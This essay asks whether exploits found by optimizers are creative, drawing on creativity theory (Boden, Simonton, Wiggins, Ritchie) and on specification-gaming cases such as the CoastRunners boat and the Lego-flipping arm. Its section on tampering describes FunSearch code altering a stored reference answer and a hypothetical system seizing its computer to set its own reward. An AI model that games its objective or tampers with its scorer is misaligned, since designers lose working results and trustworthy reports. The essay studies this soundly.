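# Is an Optimizer's Exploit Creative? Value Judged by the Stated Objective or by the Designer's Intent

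## What an exploit is and what definitions of creativity ask of it

Psychologists and philosophers mostly define a creative thing as one that is both new and valuable. Search and learning algorithms regularly find solutions that are new, surprise the people running them, and score extremely well on the measure they chose, but fail to do what those people wanted. Whether such a solution is creative depends on who or what judges its value, which the usual definitions leave open.

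A well-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of the AI company OpenAI, describes a program the company trained to maximize that score. The program found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, reaching them each time just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players did.

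### Optimizers, objectives and exploits

The program was an *optimizer*, a procedure that searches for solutions that score highly on a given measure. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts by trial and error towards actions that earn more. Evolutionary algorithms are also optimizers. They make random changes to a population of candidates and breed the next generation from the best ones. The *stated objective* is the measure exactly as someone wrote it and the computer calculates it, which for the boat was points for targets. The *designer intent* is what the people who set the objective wanted it to achieve, here a boat that races to the finish. An *exploit* is a solution that scores highly on the stated objective but does not fulfil the designer intent.

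"Designer" here means the people who chose the objective, because nobody at OpenAI designed the scoring rule. Clark and Amodei explain that the company assumed the game's score would reflect the goal of finishing, and so put the game into an internal benchmark for learning systems on racing games. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) describes the points as a proxy, which the researchers adopted because they believed an agent learning to maximize them would learn to play as a human does. The boat failed to do what the people who chose the objective intended, but the game's makers may have been happy with a score that had little to do with finishing.

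Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the phrase of their title for behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many researchers say "reward hacking" instead, and some have given that term a formal definition. One of the examples in the 2020 post is a robot arm whose designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm simply flipped the red block over. The fault can also lie in the environment. A simulated robot that its maker wanted to walk learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, which a bug in the simulator allowed. (Krakovna and colleagues retell the boat's story as well, though in their version the points were a "shaping reward", extra reward that a designer adds to guide learning.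 OpenAI's account is first-hand, and in it the points came with the game.)

People who collect these cases call them creative. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers, some about breakthroughs and some about exploits, and applies the word to both. According to the paper, the same process of optimization produces the breakthroughs and the solutions that satisfy the letter of a task but miss its purpose. Calling exploits creative may be loose usage, but taken literally it conflicts with what most definitions of creativity require.

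### What the definitions require

What psychologists call the standard definition of creativity, as Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger stated it in a 2012 article, requires both originality and effectiveness. Runco and Jaeger traced it to papers that Morris Stein and Frank Barron published in the 1950s. Researchers since then have worded the second requirement in many ways, including "useful", "fit", "appropriate", "correct" and "worthwhile".

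Theorists require value as well as novelty because many new things are merely odd. A meaningless string of letters may never have existed before, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that it doesn't merit the compliment of the word "creative". The value criterion excludes such things, which Kant called "original nonsense".

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden also requires surprise. She defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas or objects that are "new, surprising, and valuable". "New" can mean new to the person who has the idea, which she calls psychological creativity, or new in all of history. She gives "surprising" three senses and thinks nobody could say how many "valuable" has.

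The lagoon boat does well on the first two conditions, novelty and surprise. Its route was new to the system that found it, which is enough for psychological creativity even if a human player had circled the same lagoon years before. The route also fits one of Boden's kinds of surprise, the discovery that familiar rules allow something one hadn't noticed, because the scoring rule had always permitted the loop.

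Boden expects the remaining requirement, value, to cause trouble. Values change, they differ between cultures, and groups within one culture dispute them, so she concludes that many arguments about creativity are really arguments about value. She notes that when an evolutionary program makes pictures, a person usually picks the best ones in each generation, because no one can state aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to apply them. In better-regulated domains, such as the design of new molecules, people often can state the criteria, and the program does the selecting. OpenAI treated the boat race as a domain with a ready-made criterion, which was clear enough but measured the wrong thing.

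### The boat's creativity in numbers

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, turned the three conditions into a formula. The Patent Office asks whether an invention is new, useful and nonobvious; Simonton renames the last of these surprise and multiplies:

C = N × U × S

C is creativity, N is novelty, U is utility and S is surprise, and each runs from 0 to 1. The factors are deliberately multiplied, so a zero in any one of them makes C zero. Adding them would rate a wheel reinvented in the 21st century as highly creative because it is useful, and an airplane made of cinderblocks as highly creative because it is original. Simonton calls an idea with full novelty, full surprise and no utility "crazy".

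Now take some invented scores for the boat. Let novelty be 0.8 and surprise 0.9. Neither figure comes from any measurement, and the argument would run the same with others, provided they are above zero. If the game's score settles how useful the boat's solution is, then the solution is very useful, since it beat human players. Let U be 0.9:

C = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648

If useful means getting to the finish, the boat never got there, and U is 0:

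C = 0.8 × 0 × 0.9 = 0

So the same boat, on the same path through the same water, is either strikingly creative or not creative at all.

The zero does depend on treating the finish as all or nothing. Someone who gives the boat a utility of 0.1, perhaps because it at least learned to steer, gets 0.072. The effect of that partial credit depends on the formula. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, object that the plain product makes middling scores too low (two factors of 0.5 give only 0.25) and propose a weighted geometric mean instead. For three equally weighted factors, this is the cube root of the product. The boat then scores about 0.87 if utility is measured in points, and about 0.42 with the partial credit. But Kim and Runco deliberately keep the rule that a zero on any factor makes the whole score zero. A boat with no utility therefore scores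 zero under either formula, so the disagreement has to be about U.

Simonton expected assessments to differ. He separates the values that a creator assigns to N, U and S from those assigned by outside experts, such as a patent examiner or a journal editor. His example is a water wheel that Hesse and Pelton invented independently, in indistinguishable versions, in the California gold mines of the 1870s. Hesse thought it a more or less obvious extension of an earlier device and didn't bother to apply for a patent. Pelton discovered it through a chance event with splashing water and found it surprising. Because the utility was identical but the surprise was not, one device has two creativity scores. With the boat, surprise stays the same and utility varies. A set of Simonton's slides, hosted by UC Davis (2021), lists the individual, the field, society and history as possible answers to the question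 "Who makes the assessments?"

None of those is a reward function, but one step in Simonton's mathematics would allow one. He connects the three factors to a trial-and-error model of thought, in which a creator produces variants without knowing which will work and keeps those that pass some test. In this model, U is approximately the probability that a variant gets selected. Simonton had human problem-solving in mind, but the model also fits a reinforcement-learning system rather well, with the reward as the test. On that reading, U is usefulness by the stated objective, and the boat keeps its 0.648. A patent examiner who asked whether the invention wins boat races would reject it.

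Some conditions on creativity concern how a thing came about rather than its value. Kim and Runco let evaluators add a factor for intentionality, which they set at 0 for anything that a machine produces alone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who hold that only an agent's products can be creative. If such conditions hold, the boat's exploit isn't creative whatever its value, but neither is any success that a machine achieves by itself, including the ones that its designers celebrate. These conditions therefore can't be used to distinguish exploits from the successes that designers wanted, which the value criterion is supposed to do.

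### Value by objective and value by intent

Objective and intent can each give a high or a low verdict, which makes four combinations.

| | High value by designer intent | Low value by designer intent |
|---|---|---|
| **High value by stated objective** | AlphaGo's Move 37 | The CoastRunners boat in its lagoon |
| **Low value by stated objective** | A boat that wins the race and hits no targets (imaginary) | Simonton's cinderblock airplane |

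In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo astonished expert players with Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. The move served both the stated objective and the designers' intent, since both were to win the game. The cinderblock airplane fails by both standards, assuming its builder wanted it to fly and would have scored it on flying. In these two cases, the objective and the intent lead to the same verdict.

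The imaginary boat is the opposite of the lagoon boat. It does everything OpenAI hoped for but scores almost nothing, because only hitting targets earns points. Real cases like this exist, such as when a faulty test rejects correct code. They attract less comment than exploits do, probably because optimizers tend to discard solutions that score badly, so people rarely see them.

Krakovna and colleagues use a simpler picture, a single spectrum that runs from desirable novel solutions to undesirable ones as the specification gets worse. Move 37 is at the good end and the flipped Lego block is at the bad end. They concede that they have no objective way to distinguish the two types of solution. Anyone who wants to reserve "creative" for the good end will therefore need more than the solution and its score. They will have to consider what the designers wanted, or apply some other standard.

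### Which norm, and which judge

Colin (2017) argues in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* that the standard definition can't itself supply that standard, and finds two gaps in it.

The first gap concerns what Colin calls context and norm. A thing is original only relative to a context, meaning some group or history, and effective only relative to a norm, meaning some goals, criteria or values. Few researchers believe in absolute originality or effectiveness, so a full statement would call a thing creative with respect to a particular context and norm. In Colin's example, a New Caledonian crow named Betty built a tool to get at some food without ever having made such a tool or seen another crow make one. Her tool was original in her own history and effective for her own purpose. When people call Van Gogh creative, they measure him against the history of art and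 by the norms of today's critics and connoisseurs. Colin argues that Betty and Van Gogh are creative in different senses, so it would be a mistake to rank them on one scale and call the painter more creative.

On this view, the boat is creative with respect to the score and uncreative with respect to the race, and the two statements are compatible. But people who call an exploit creative, or deny that it is, rarely add the qualification, and they seem to disagree about which norm the word should imply when it is used alone. The boat is also a harder case than Betty the crow. Betty wanted the food, so there is no doubt whose norm her tool met, whereas the boat's reward was set by people who meant it to stand for success in the race.

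Colin's second gap concerns the judge. Runco and Jaeger acknowledge that the standard definition "does not say anything about who is to judge each" criterion, and some theorists make a judge's verdict part of what creativity is. Colin suspects these theorists think a creator can change the norms of the people judging. This goes beyond listing each group's norms and saying that Van Gogh's paintings failed those of his contemporaries and met those of later critics. He quotes Proust's passage on Renoir, which compares the original painter to an oculist whose treatment isn't always agreeable but leaves people seeing the world differently. Unlike a written norm, which stays the same until somebody rewrites it, a judge may come to see a work differently. Colin also notes that if creativity depends on a judge, nobody can assess a person's creativity in isolation, as psychologists who study individual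 minds in the laboratory need to do.

There are four plausible standards for judging an exploit's value. The first two are the stated objective, by which every exploit succeeds, and the designer's intent, by which every exploit fails. The third comes from the philosopher Berys Gaut, who requires a creative product to be good of its kind, whether or not it is good overall. The fourth is whether the community that receives the product takes it up. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird don't require value at all. They hold that a new thing that came about in the right way can be creative even if it is no good to anyone, including its maker.

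## The stated objective as the judge

People who call exploits creative could defend the word with a short argument:

1. A thing is valuable only by some standard.
2. The only standard an optimizer works with is its stated objective.
3. An exploit scores highly on that objective, and does so in a new way.
4. An exploit is therefore new and valuable, which is all that the standard definition requires.

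The first premise is the least controversial. Bhattacharjya, in *Preference Models for Creative Artifacts and Systems*, holds that a judgment of creativity means nothing without an evaluator, which can be a person or a machine. The third premise is nearly true by definition, since every exploit has a high score and most of those people write about were new to the systems that found them.

The second premise is a fair description of how optimizers work. In the Lego task, the designers wanted a stack, but that wish affected the robot arm only through the reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. Any other way of raising the face to the same height earned the same reward.

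But the conclusion follows only if people should judge a solution by the standard that guided the search for it, and none of the premises establishes that. Krakovna and colleagues compare specification gaming to a student who earns good marks on homework by copying someone else's answers. The student deserves some blame for knowing that the homework was meant for learning, while it would be silly to blame the arm, which had no such knowledge. But the arm's ignorance doesn't make the flipped block any more useful to someone who wants a stack.

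The way people explain optimizers' successes gives the argument some extra support. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who was with the DeepMind team at AlphaGo's match in Seoul, on why Move 37 was creative. Silver describes learning by self-play as a creative process in which the system tries new strategies, keeps what works, and accumulates millions of tiny discoveries. For AlphaGo, "what works" meant what wins games, which was its stated objective. The Lego arm also tried things and kept what worked by its own objective, so anyone who finds the process creative in one case should explain why it isn't in the other. Silver doesn't rely on the process alone, though, since he also says that the move helped to win the game and that Go players now think it reasonable.

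### DeepMind's two perspectives

Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind, describe two views of specification gaming, one of which seems to endorse the stated objective as the judge. Researchers who develop reinforcement-learning algorithms want agents that can learn to achieve any objective they are given. When these researchers use Atari games to test whether an algorithm can solve difficult tasks, for example, it doesn't matter whether the agent scores points through a loophole. From this perspective, specification gaming is "a good sign", because the agent has found a new way to achieve the specified objective.

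For someone who wants the blocks stacked, the same ingenuity is a problem, which Krakovna and colleagues trace to the specification rather than the learning algorithm. The Lego reward counted only while the arm wasn't touching the red block, but the arm could earn it by turning the block over, without the fairly difficult manoeuvre of picking it up and setting it down on the blue one. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily leave out one of these conditions because people take them all for granted when they imagine a stack.

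The "good sign" is evidence about the algorithm, and it doesn't make the solution itself valuable. Krakovna and colleagues note that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. An intricate exploit is therefore decent evidence of a powerful search. The Lego flip is weaker evidence, because it was the easier of the two ways to collect the reward.

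The first perspective may not take the objective as judge. Researchers who test an algorithm on Atari games want a high score by any route, so a loophole gives them what they want. Their agent's solution isn't an exploit under the definition used here, because it doesn't fail the designer's intent. The score is the standard in this setting because the researchers have decided that, for the moment, it is all they care about. Using a game as a benchmark doesn't guarantee that attitude, since OpenAI also put CoastRunners into a benchmark and still hoped its agent would race the boat.

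### Value as a function

Researchers in computational creativity build and study programs that make things such as poems, pictures and jokes. Theorists in the field often write value as a function, so a reward can easily replace the evaluator.

Bhattacharjya's version is a function v that takes an item's novelty and quality, each scored from 0 to 1, and returns a single number. It represents an evaluator's preferences if v(x) is at least as large as v(y) exactly when the evaluator likes x at least as much as y. The function can combine the two scores in different ways. In one example, Bhattacharjya adds them with a weight of 0.7 on novelty, so an item with full novelty and no quality still gets 0.7. Multiplying the scores, as Simonton's formula does, gives that item zero.

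A reward function can fill the role of v as far as the mathematics is concerned. But Bhattacharjya also considers what happens when a system ranks items by one function and its user prefers them by another, and defines the user's loss as:

Loss = (value to the user of the best item available) − (value to the user of the item the system chose)

In simulations where the system averaged novelty and quality but the user weighed them differently, the expected loss could reach about 10 to 12 percent. The loss is larger in the Lego case. If the designers value a proper stack at 1 and a flipped block at 0, and the arm settles on the flip, the loss is 1 − 0 = 1, the full value available to them. If the reward is used as the user's function instead, the loss is zero. The formula accurately measures the gap between two evaluators, but someone has to decide which one is the user.

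*Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, by Ventura and Brown, comes closer to saying outright that high scores and creativity are the same thing. It defines G as the set of good artifacts a creator is looking for among all the possible artifacts in a domain. If creative objects score 1 and uncreative objects score 0, then optimizing the score is "exactly equivalent to searching for creative objects". This equivalence holds only because Ventura and Brown assigned the 1s to the creative objects to begin with, so it doesn't make every successful exploit creative. An exploit is an object that scores 1 even though the score's designer would have left it out of G.

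Their main interest is in how rare the good objects are, which they measure with a density:

d = |G| / |B|

Of the 17,576 possible strings of three letters, 1,340 are English words, so the density d is about 0.076, and finding a word takes no creativity. When d is tiny, most strategies fail, and any that succeeds looks creative. A loose specification increases the density. The Lego reward, for example, counted flipped blocks as well as stacked ones. Someone who accepts the objective as judge can therefore still rank exploits, since a rare and intricate loophole may show much more creativity than one that almost any search would find.

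### Wiggins's framework and the flipped block

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, built the formal picture that Ventura and Brown start from. He wanted to make precise Boden's idea that creative thinking explores a space of possible ideas and sometimes transforms it. His framework has four main parts:

- U, the universe, contains every possible concept, including unfinished ones.
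- R is a set of rules for what belongs to the domain. Applying R to U picks out the conceptual space, the things that count as examples of the kind.
- T is a set of rules for traversal, meaning how a particular creator gets from one idea to the next.
- E is a set of rules for evaluation, which pick out the good ones.

An expert organist who can harmonize a hymn tune at sight in the style of Bach and a student struggling with a first attempt share the same R, the rules of Bach's harmony, but differ in T. Keeping R separate from E allows something to be a chorale without being a good one.

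T may lead a creator outside the space that R defines, and Wiggins calls this aberration. He chose the unflattering word on purpose, because the art world often greets changes of style with hostility. Let B now stand for everything a creator produces outside R, and V for the part of B that E approves. There are three cases:

- In perfect aberration, V = B, and every stray product is good.
- In productive aberration, V contains some of B but not all of it.
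- In pointless aberration, V is empty.

After perfect aberration, the domain should change so that R admits the new things. After pointless aberration, the creator should change T to stop producing them. Productive aberration calls for some of both changes.

The Lego arm fits this scheme if U contains every arrangement of the two blocks, R requires the red block to rest on the blue one, and T is the arm's learned behaviour. Suppose the flipped block is the arm's only output outside R. The flipped block's class then depends on where E comes from and on whether one accepts this R.

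| What R admits | Where E comes from | Class of the flipped block | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red block resting on blue | The written objective | Perfect aberration | Revise R to admit the flipped block |
| Red block resting on blue | The designers' standard | Pointless aberration | Change T so that the arm stops flipping |
| Anything the arm can do | The written objective | No aberration, just a good find | None |

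Someone who judges only by the written objective should probably prefer the last row. The reward did not define a stack, so on this reading the arm had no rule to break.

The first row oddly implies that people ought to revise their idea of a stack to include a red block lying upside down by itself. Such revisions make sense in other cases. Wiggins uses Boden's example of the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring when the accepted rules allowed only chains. Kekulé broke R, but chemists judged theories by whether they explained the chemical data, and the ring did. Because E was independent of the old R and chemists had good reason to care about it, it could justify changing R. Nobody had a comparable reason to care about the height of a block's bottom face, apart from its connection to stacking.

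Wiggins doesn't settle who supplies E. In *An observer-oriented theory of creativity for the evaluation of creative systems*, Miller and Jhala note that he deliberately leaves evaluation for later, and they extend his framework with human or computational observers who have their own rules. Wiggins defines value as what makes an artifact desirable "in the context in which it is produced", and the context of the flip could be either the training run or the laboratory that wanted a stack. He is a little more definite about aberration, saying that whether a stray product is acceptable depends on the audience the creator is working for. That sounds more like the laboratory, although a strict defender of the objective could reply that the arm's only audience was its reward.

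### Ritchie's ratings

Wiggins describes how a creative system works, while Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, proposes ways to assess its output. He normally expects human judges to rate each product from 0 to 1 on typicality (how far it is an example of the intended kind) and quality (how good an example it is). In tests of the joke-writing program JAPE, for instance, judges considered whether each item was a joke and how funny it was.

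Ritchie combines these ratings into 18 criteria, several of which also check whether a result repeats the examples that guided the program's construction. Criterion 6 is the share of all results that are untypical but good. Criterion 18 is the same share among the new results only. Ritchie says people sometimes regard this mix of novelty and quality as the most creative.

An exploit has low typicality, since a flipped block is hardly an example of a stack. Its quality depends on the judge. Consider an invented run of ten different results, with eight flips and two proper stacks that repeat examples the designers already had. Give the flips a typicality of 0.1 and the stacks 1, and draw the line between low and high at 0.5. If the reward supplies the quality rating, all ten results are good:

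Criterion 6 = 8/10 = 0.8

Criterion 18 = 8/8 = 1

If human judges rate the flips as worthless, the run scores 0 on both criteria. Its score on the most demanding criterion is therefore either the highest possible or 0, depending on how value is judged.

Francisco Pereira and colleagues used something like the stated objective to judge Divago, a program that blends pairs of known concepts, such as a horse and a bird, to meet a goal like "something which flies and is a transport means". They applied Ritchie's criteria without human judges, and measured quality by how well each blend met the goal that guided the program's search. In one domain, the invention of new creatures, every result got the top rating for quality.

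Ritchie doesn't call this wrong, but he objects to presenting it as the same measurement. Poems and jokes are good in a loose sense, but when the goal defines quality, Divago's success has an exact definition and a computer can detect it, as with a program that draws up class timetables. Ritchie isn't sure that his criteria suit this simpler situation, and he complains that such redefinitions "disguise what is being measured". The same complaint applies to exploits. Judging their creativity by the reward is fine as long as nobody presents the result as the one human judges would have given.

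### Tampering with the scorer

If the score determines value, an optimizer can produce something of the highest value by interfering with the scorer. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for computer programs, has produced code that altered the stored reference answer used to check its work. Krakovna and colleagues discuss this kind of behaviour as reward tampering. They note that every specification exists physically somewhere, as a function on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, and that a system acting in the real world may be able to change it. A system for directing traffic, for example, could nudge its users towards destinations that are easier to reach than the ones they wanted. A very advanced system might take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward to a high number. Judged by the score alone, doing this would be at least as good as any real solution.

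A defender of the objective can reply that tampering replaces the objective instead of meeting it. This works well enough for the reward that a system sets directly, because the original function never calculated it. It works less well for the altered reference answer, because the scorer still compared the program's output with the stored answer, as it was written to do, and found a match. To reject that match, the defender has to say that the stored answer was supposed to be the right one, which is an appeal to the designers' purpose.

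Another reply is that tampering has value but little novelty. Altering the answer works the same way on every task that stores its answer within reach, so the trick is only new once. Miller and Jhala offer a reason why it should then stop looking creative. On their account, an observer tends to find a product creative when it follows from rules the observer hasn't yet learned, and the impression can fade once the observer learns them. But a defender who relies on this reply still has to accept that the first program to overwrite an answer file did something new and of the highest value. Some people would be happy to say so, since programmers do admire a clever hack, though usually for the cleverness and seldom for the resulting answer.

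### A random generator that passes

Another objection is that something can meet formal criteria without any creativity. Ventura's *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems* illustrates this with an imaginary program, RASTER, meant to make black-and-white pictures of recognizable scenes, 450 pixels by 350. RASTER fills a grid with random pixels, picks a random picture from the web, converts that picture to black and white, and measures the difference between the two. If the difference is below a threshold, it outputs its grid. Otherwise it starts again.

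The chance that one random grid exactly matches a given picture is 1 in 2 to the power of 157,500. Given unlimited time, though, RASTER will produce recognizable pictures, and with a low enough threshold it will produce nothing else. Ventura applies Ritchie's criteria to it. Typicality and quality both depend only on how recognizable a picture is, so no picture can be good but untypical. Because of this, and because RASTER has no set of guiding examples, 15 of the 18 criteria are redundant, undefined or empty. The remaining three are the average quality of the results, the share that are good, and the share that don't repeat the guiding examples. RASTER's score on all three approaches 1 as the threshold approaches zero. Ventura still answers the question of whether RASTER is creative with a "definite no".

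Ventura considers two repairs. The first is to require a system to do well on a good variety of criteria, but RASTER passes all three that apply to it. The second is to require efficiency, for instance by comparing the number of finished works with the number of drafts the program discarded. RASTER would fail this test badly. Ventura also imagines a faster version, iRASTER, which starts from example pictures and recombines them. It passes six of the seven criteria that apply, and he is less certain what to say about it.

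RASTER shows that doing well on a written measure isn't enough for creativity. It doesn't show that the measure is the wrong judge of value, because RASTER's pictures would do equally well with human judges. The pictures are recognizable, and Ventura suggests measuring that by asking people to vote. RASTER lacks a sensible process, and arguably novelty too, since the closer its grid comes to the web picture, the more it is a copy. Ritchie presents his criteria as a repertoire from which assessors can choose, not as a sufficient test, and he notes that they don't exclude random generation, which could serve as a baseline for comparison.

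Most exploits would also meet the efficiency requirement. The Lego arm, for example, learned from its rewards rather than trying random movements until one passed. But efficiency alone would be a poor guide to an exploit's creativity, because a search finds a loophole quickly when loopholes are common. An efficiency test would need to account for Ventura and Brown's density, giving little credit for quick success in a space full of acceptable answers.

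### Good work that fails the test

A written test can give an exploit a higher score than the designers think it deserves, but it can also fail a correct solution. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives AI models problems from real software projects and tests the code they write. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, a little over a quarter of the set, that models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4 percent of the 138, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

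A model could repair software correctly, in a way nobody had thought of, and still fail the test. If the test determines value, the repair has none, and under Simonton's formula its creativity is 0, the same as an empty file's, however original it is.

Defenders of the objective might answer that these tests grade finished models, whereas their claim is about the objective that guides a search. This doesn't help much, because developers can use such tests as a reward in training, and a faulty test would then reject the same correct repairs. A better answer is to accept the result and add that the repair is valuable by another standard, namely whether it fixes the software. This is consistent with the first premise, which is only that value is relative to some standard.

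But a defender who brings in another standard to defend the repair needs to explain why that standard doesn't also apply to the flipped block. The search had access only to the written objective in both cases, so that can't be the reason. Without another standard, it is also hard to describe what OpenAI found. If passing the test were the only measure of a good repair, "correct" would just mean "passes", and no test could reject a correct solution. This seems to be the most serious difficulty for treating the objective as the sole judge, because people routinely check tests for mistakes by comparing them with what the tests are for.

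### Whether the objective is the optimizer's own standard

Much of the second premise's appeal comes from the idea that the objective in some way belongs to the optimizer, so any other standard would be an imposition. Jennings gives a reason to doubt this in *Developing Creativity*. Anyone who builds creative software faces the problem of showing that the program is more than an extension of its developer's own creativity. Jennings argues that the program needs creative autonomy, which requires it to evaluate its creations on its own and change its standards without explicit direction.

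The Lego arm meets the first condition only partly, if at all, because the designers wrote the function that calculates its reward. Many reinforcement-learning systems learn to predict how much reward an action will bring, which lets them rate the action before receiving the reward, but they are still predicting a reward that the designers defined.

The arm clearly fails the second condition. Its behaviour changes a great deal during training, but the reward goes on measuring the height of the same face from beginning to end. In Wiggins's terms, T changes and E stays fixed. (Wiggins leaves the question of how new discoveries might alter E to future work.)

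A program that alters a reference answer without instructions changes the standard that its work has to meet. This does not seem to satisfy Jennings's second condition, because the search still selects whatever gets the highest number from the scorer. The program has changed only what it takes to get a high number.

Grace and Maher make a similar point in *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity*. Programs that generate candidates and test them against a function never decide to make something green, loud or happy unless an outsider has built that quality into the function. They contrast these programs with human designers, citing a study in which architects regularly noticed unplanned features in their own sketches and often reformulated the task as a result. In the Lego case, the flip was a discovery of this kind for the researchers, who could rewrite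 the reward, while the arm kept collecting it.

People get their standards from outside too. Architects work to a client's brief, and poets learn the sonnet from other poets. Jennings would agree, since he argues that a system can develop creative autonomy only if it is closely involved with a society of other creators and critics. But he also requires that the system be able to revise the standards it receives. An architect can persuade the client that the brief was wrong, whereas the arm cannot revise its reward for height.

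Creative autonomy doesn't separate exploits from successes, because AlphaGo didn't choose winning as its goal either and couldn't have changed it. The optimizer's lack of autonomy weakens the second premise, but it doesn't make the flipped block worthless, since Jennings's condition concerns whose creativity a product displays. The stated objective is the optimizer's standard only in the sense that it steers the search, and the people who set it wanted it to stand for something else. The Lego designers used the height of the bottom face to represent "red block on top of blue block", and they are well placed to say whether the flip achieved that.

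## The designer's intent as the judge

The point about the Lego reward may apply to objectives in general. People write an objective to describe what they want, and the description can be wrong. A solution is valuable only if it serves the purpose behind the objective, so one that scores well without serving that purpose has no value. If creativity requires value, no exploit is creative, however new and surprising.

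Researchers' habits support the claim that an objective is only an attempt to state what the designer wants. In NetHack, a dungeon-crawling computer game, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. Winning is so rare that rewarding it gives a learning system almost nothing to learn from, so researchers usually reward the game's score instead, knowing it is a substitute. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

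They also describe Peter Whidden's Pokémon Red agent. Whidden rewarded it for reaching screens it hadn't seen before, hoping it would explore. It got stuck in the first town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent then explored the map.

So designers use their intentions to correct their objectives. That alone doesn't show that creativity should be judged by their intentions, because the people who know best what they wanted aren't obviously the ones who decide what is valuable. Defenders of intent can reply that an optimizer has a task only because somebody gave it one, so that person's purpose is the natural standard for the result.

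### Proxy reward and true reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the conflict between objective and intent mathematically. A policy, written π, is a rule for how a system acts in each situation. Its return, J(π), is the total reward expected from following it, usually with later rewards counting for less. The system learns from a *proxy reward*, which is the stated objective. The *true reward*, which measures how well the system does what people want, is the designer's intent written as if it were also a function.

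Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ increases the return under one reward function and reduces it under the other. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the two reward functions are unhackable.

This example compares three policies for the boat race. The returns are invented, but the gap between the top two matches the 20 percent by which the boat outscored human players.

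| Policy | Proxy return (points) | True return (1 for finishing) |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the race | 100 | 1 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 120 | 0 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |

Two reward functions are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. Finishing and circling are such a pair, because circling earns more points and finishing earns more true reward. The other two pairs don't reverse. Finishing beats standing still on both measures, and circling beats standing still on points but ties with it on true reward.

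The result depends on which policies are available. If the boat could only finish or stand still, the same two reward functions would be unhackable. The designers could also make them unhackable by changing the environment. If the targets never reappeared and circling earned only 30 points, finishing would be best under both functions, and no two policies would be ranked in opposite orders.

Even this repair fails if the boat can act at random. Consider a policy that finishes the race with probability 0.2 and otherwise stands still:

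Proxy return = 0.2 × 100 = 20

True return = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

Circling earns 30 points but no true reward, so it does better on the proxy and worse on the true reward, and the pair is hackable again. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result: over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return.

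With a finite list of policies, a proxy can leave out part of the true reward without becoming hackable. In one of their examples, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, though the true rewards are 1 and 2.

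These results give designers good reason to expect that some exploit of their objective exists, but Skalse and colleagues stress that an optimizer may not find one. They also acknowledge that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because it treats the proxy and the true reward function alike. A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return counts against the proxy as much as an exploit does, although an optimizer is unlikely to find such a policy. Their example is a system that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

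The definition stays the same if the two functions are swapped, so we can use it to detect a conflict between two standards but not to decide which one is right. The word "true" marks the standard people care about, and their reasons for caring about it have to come from outside the mathematics.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, measured returns in a similar case. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The proxy counts the squares where a cheap sensor detects no dirt, and the true reward counts the dirt that reaches a bin. The robot can also cover dirt with a rug, which hides it from the sensor. Osei wrote one policy that always covers dirt and another that always takes it to the bin, and tested both on 20 random layouts. The covering policy averaged 24.0 on the proxy and 0.0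 on the true reward, and the bin policy averaged 23.9 and 3.6. A system that learned from the proxy on a single layout covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

On those averages, the two policies only just meet the definition of a hackable pair. If the honest policy had also scored 24.0, the proxy returns would have tied and there would have been no strict reversal, but the robot's owner would be no happier about the dirt under the rug. The formal definition therefore covers cases where the proxy gives the wrong behaviour a higher return, but not cases where it gives both behaviours the same return.

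### Unexpected, unintended and unwanted

People often call exploits unexpected, unintended or unwanted as if the words meant the same thing. A result is unexpected if the designers didn't predict it, unintended if they weren't trying to bring it about, and unwanted if it goes against what they care about. If we judge a result by the designers' intent, only being unwanted should count against its value. Being unexpected even counts in favour of creativity on Boden's definition, which requires surprise.

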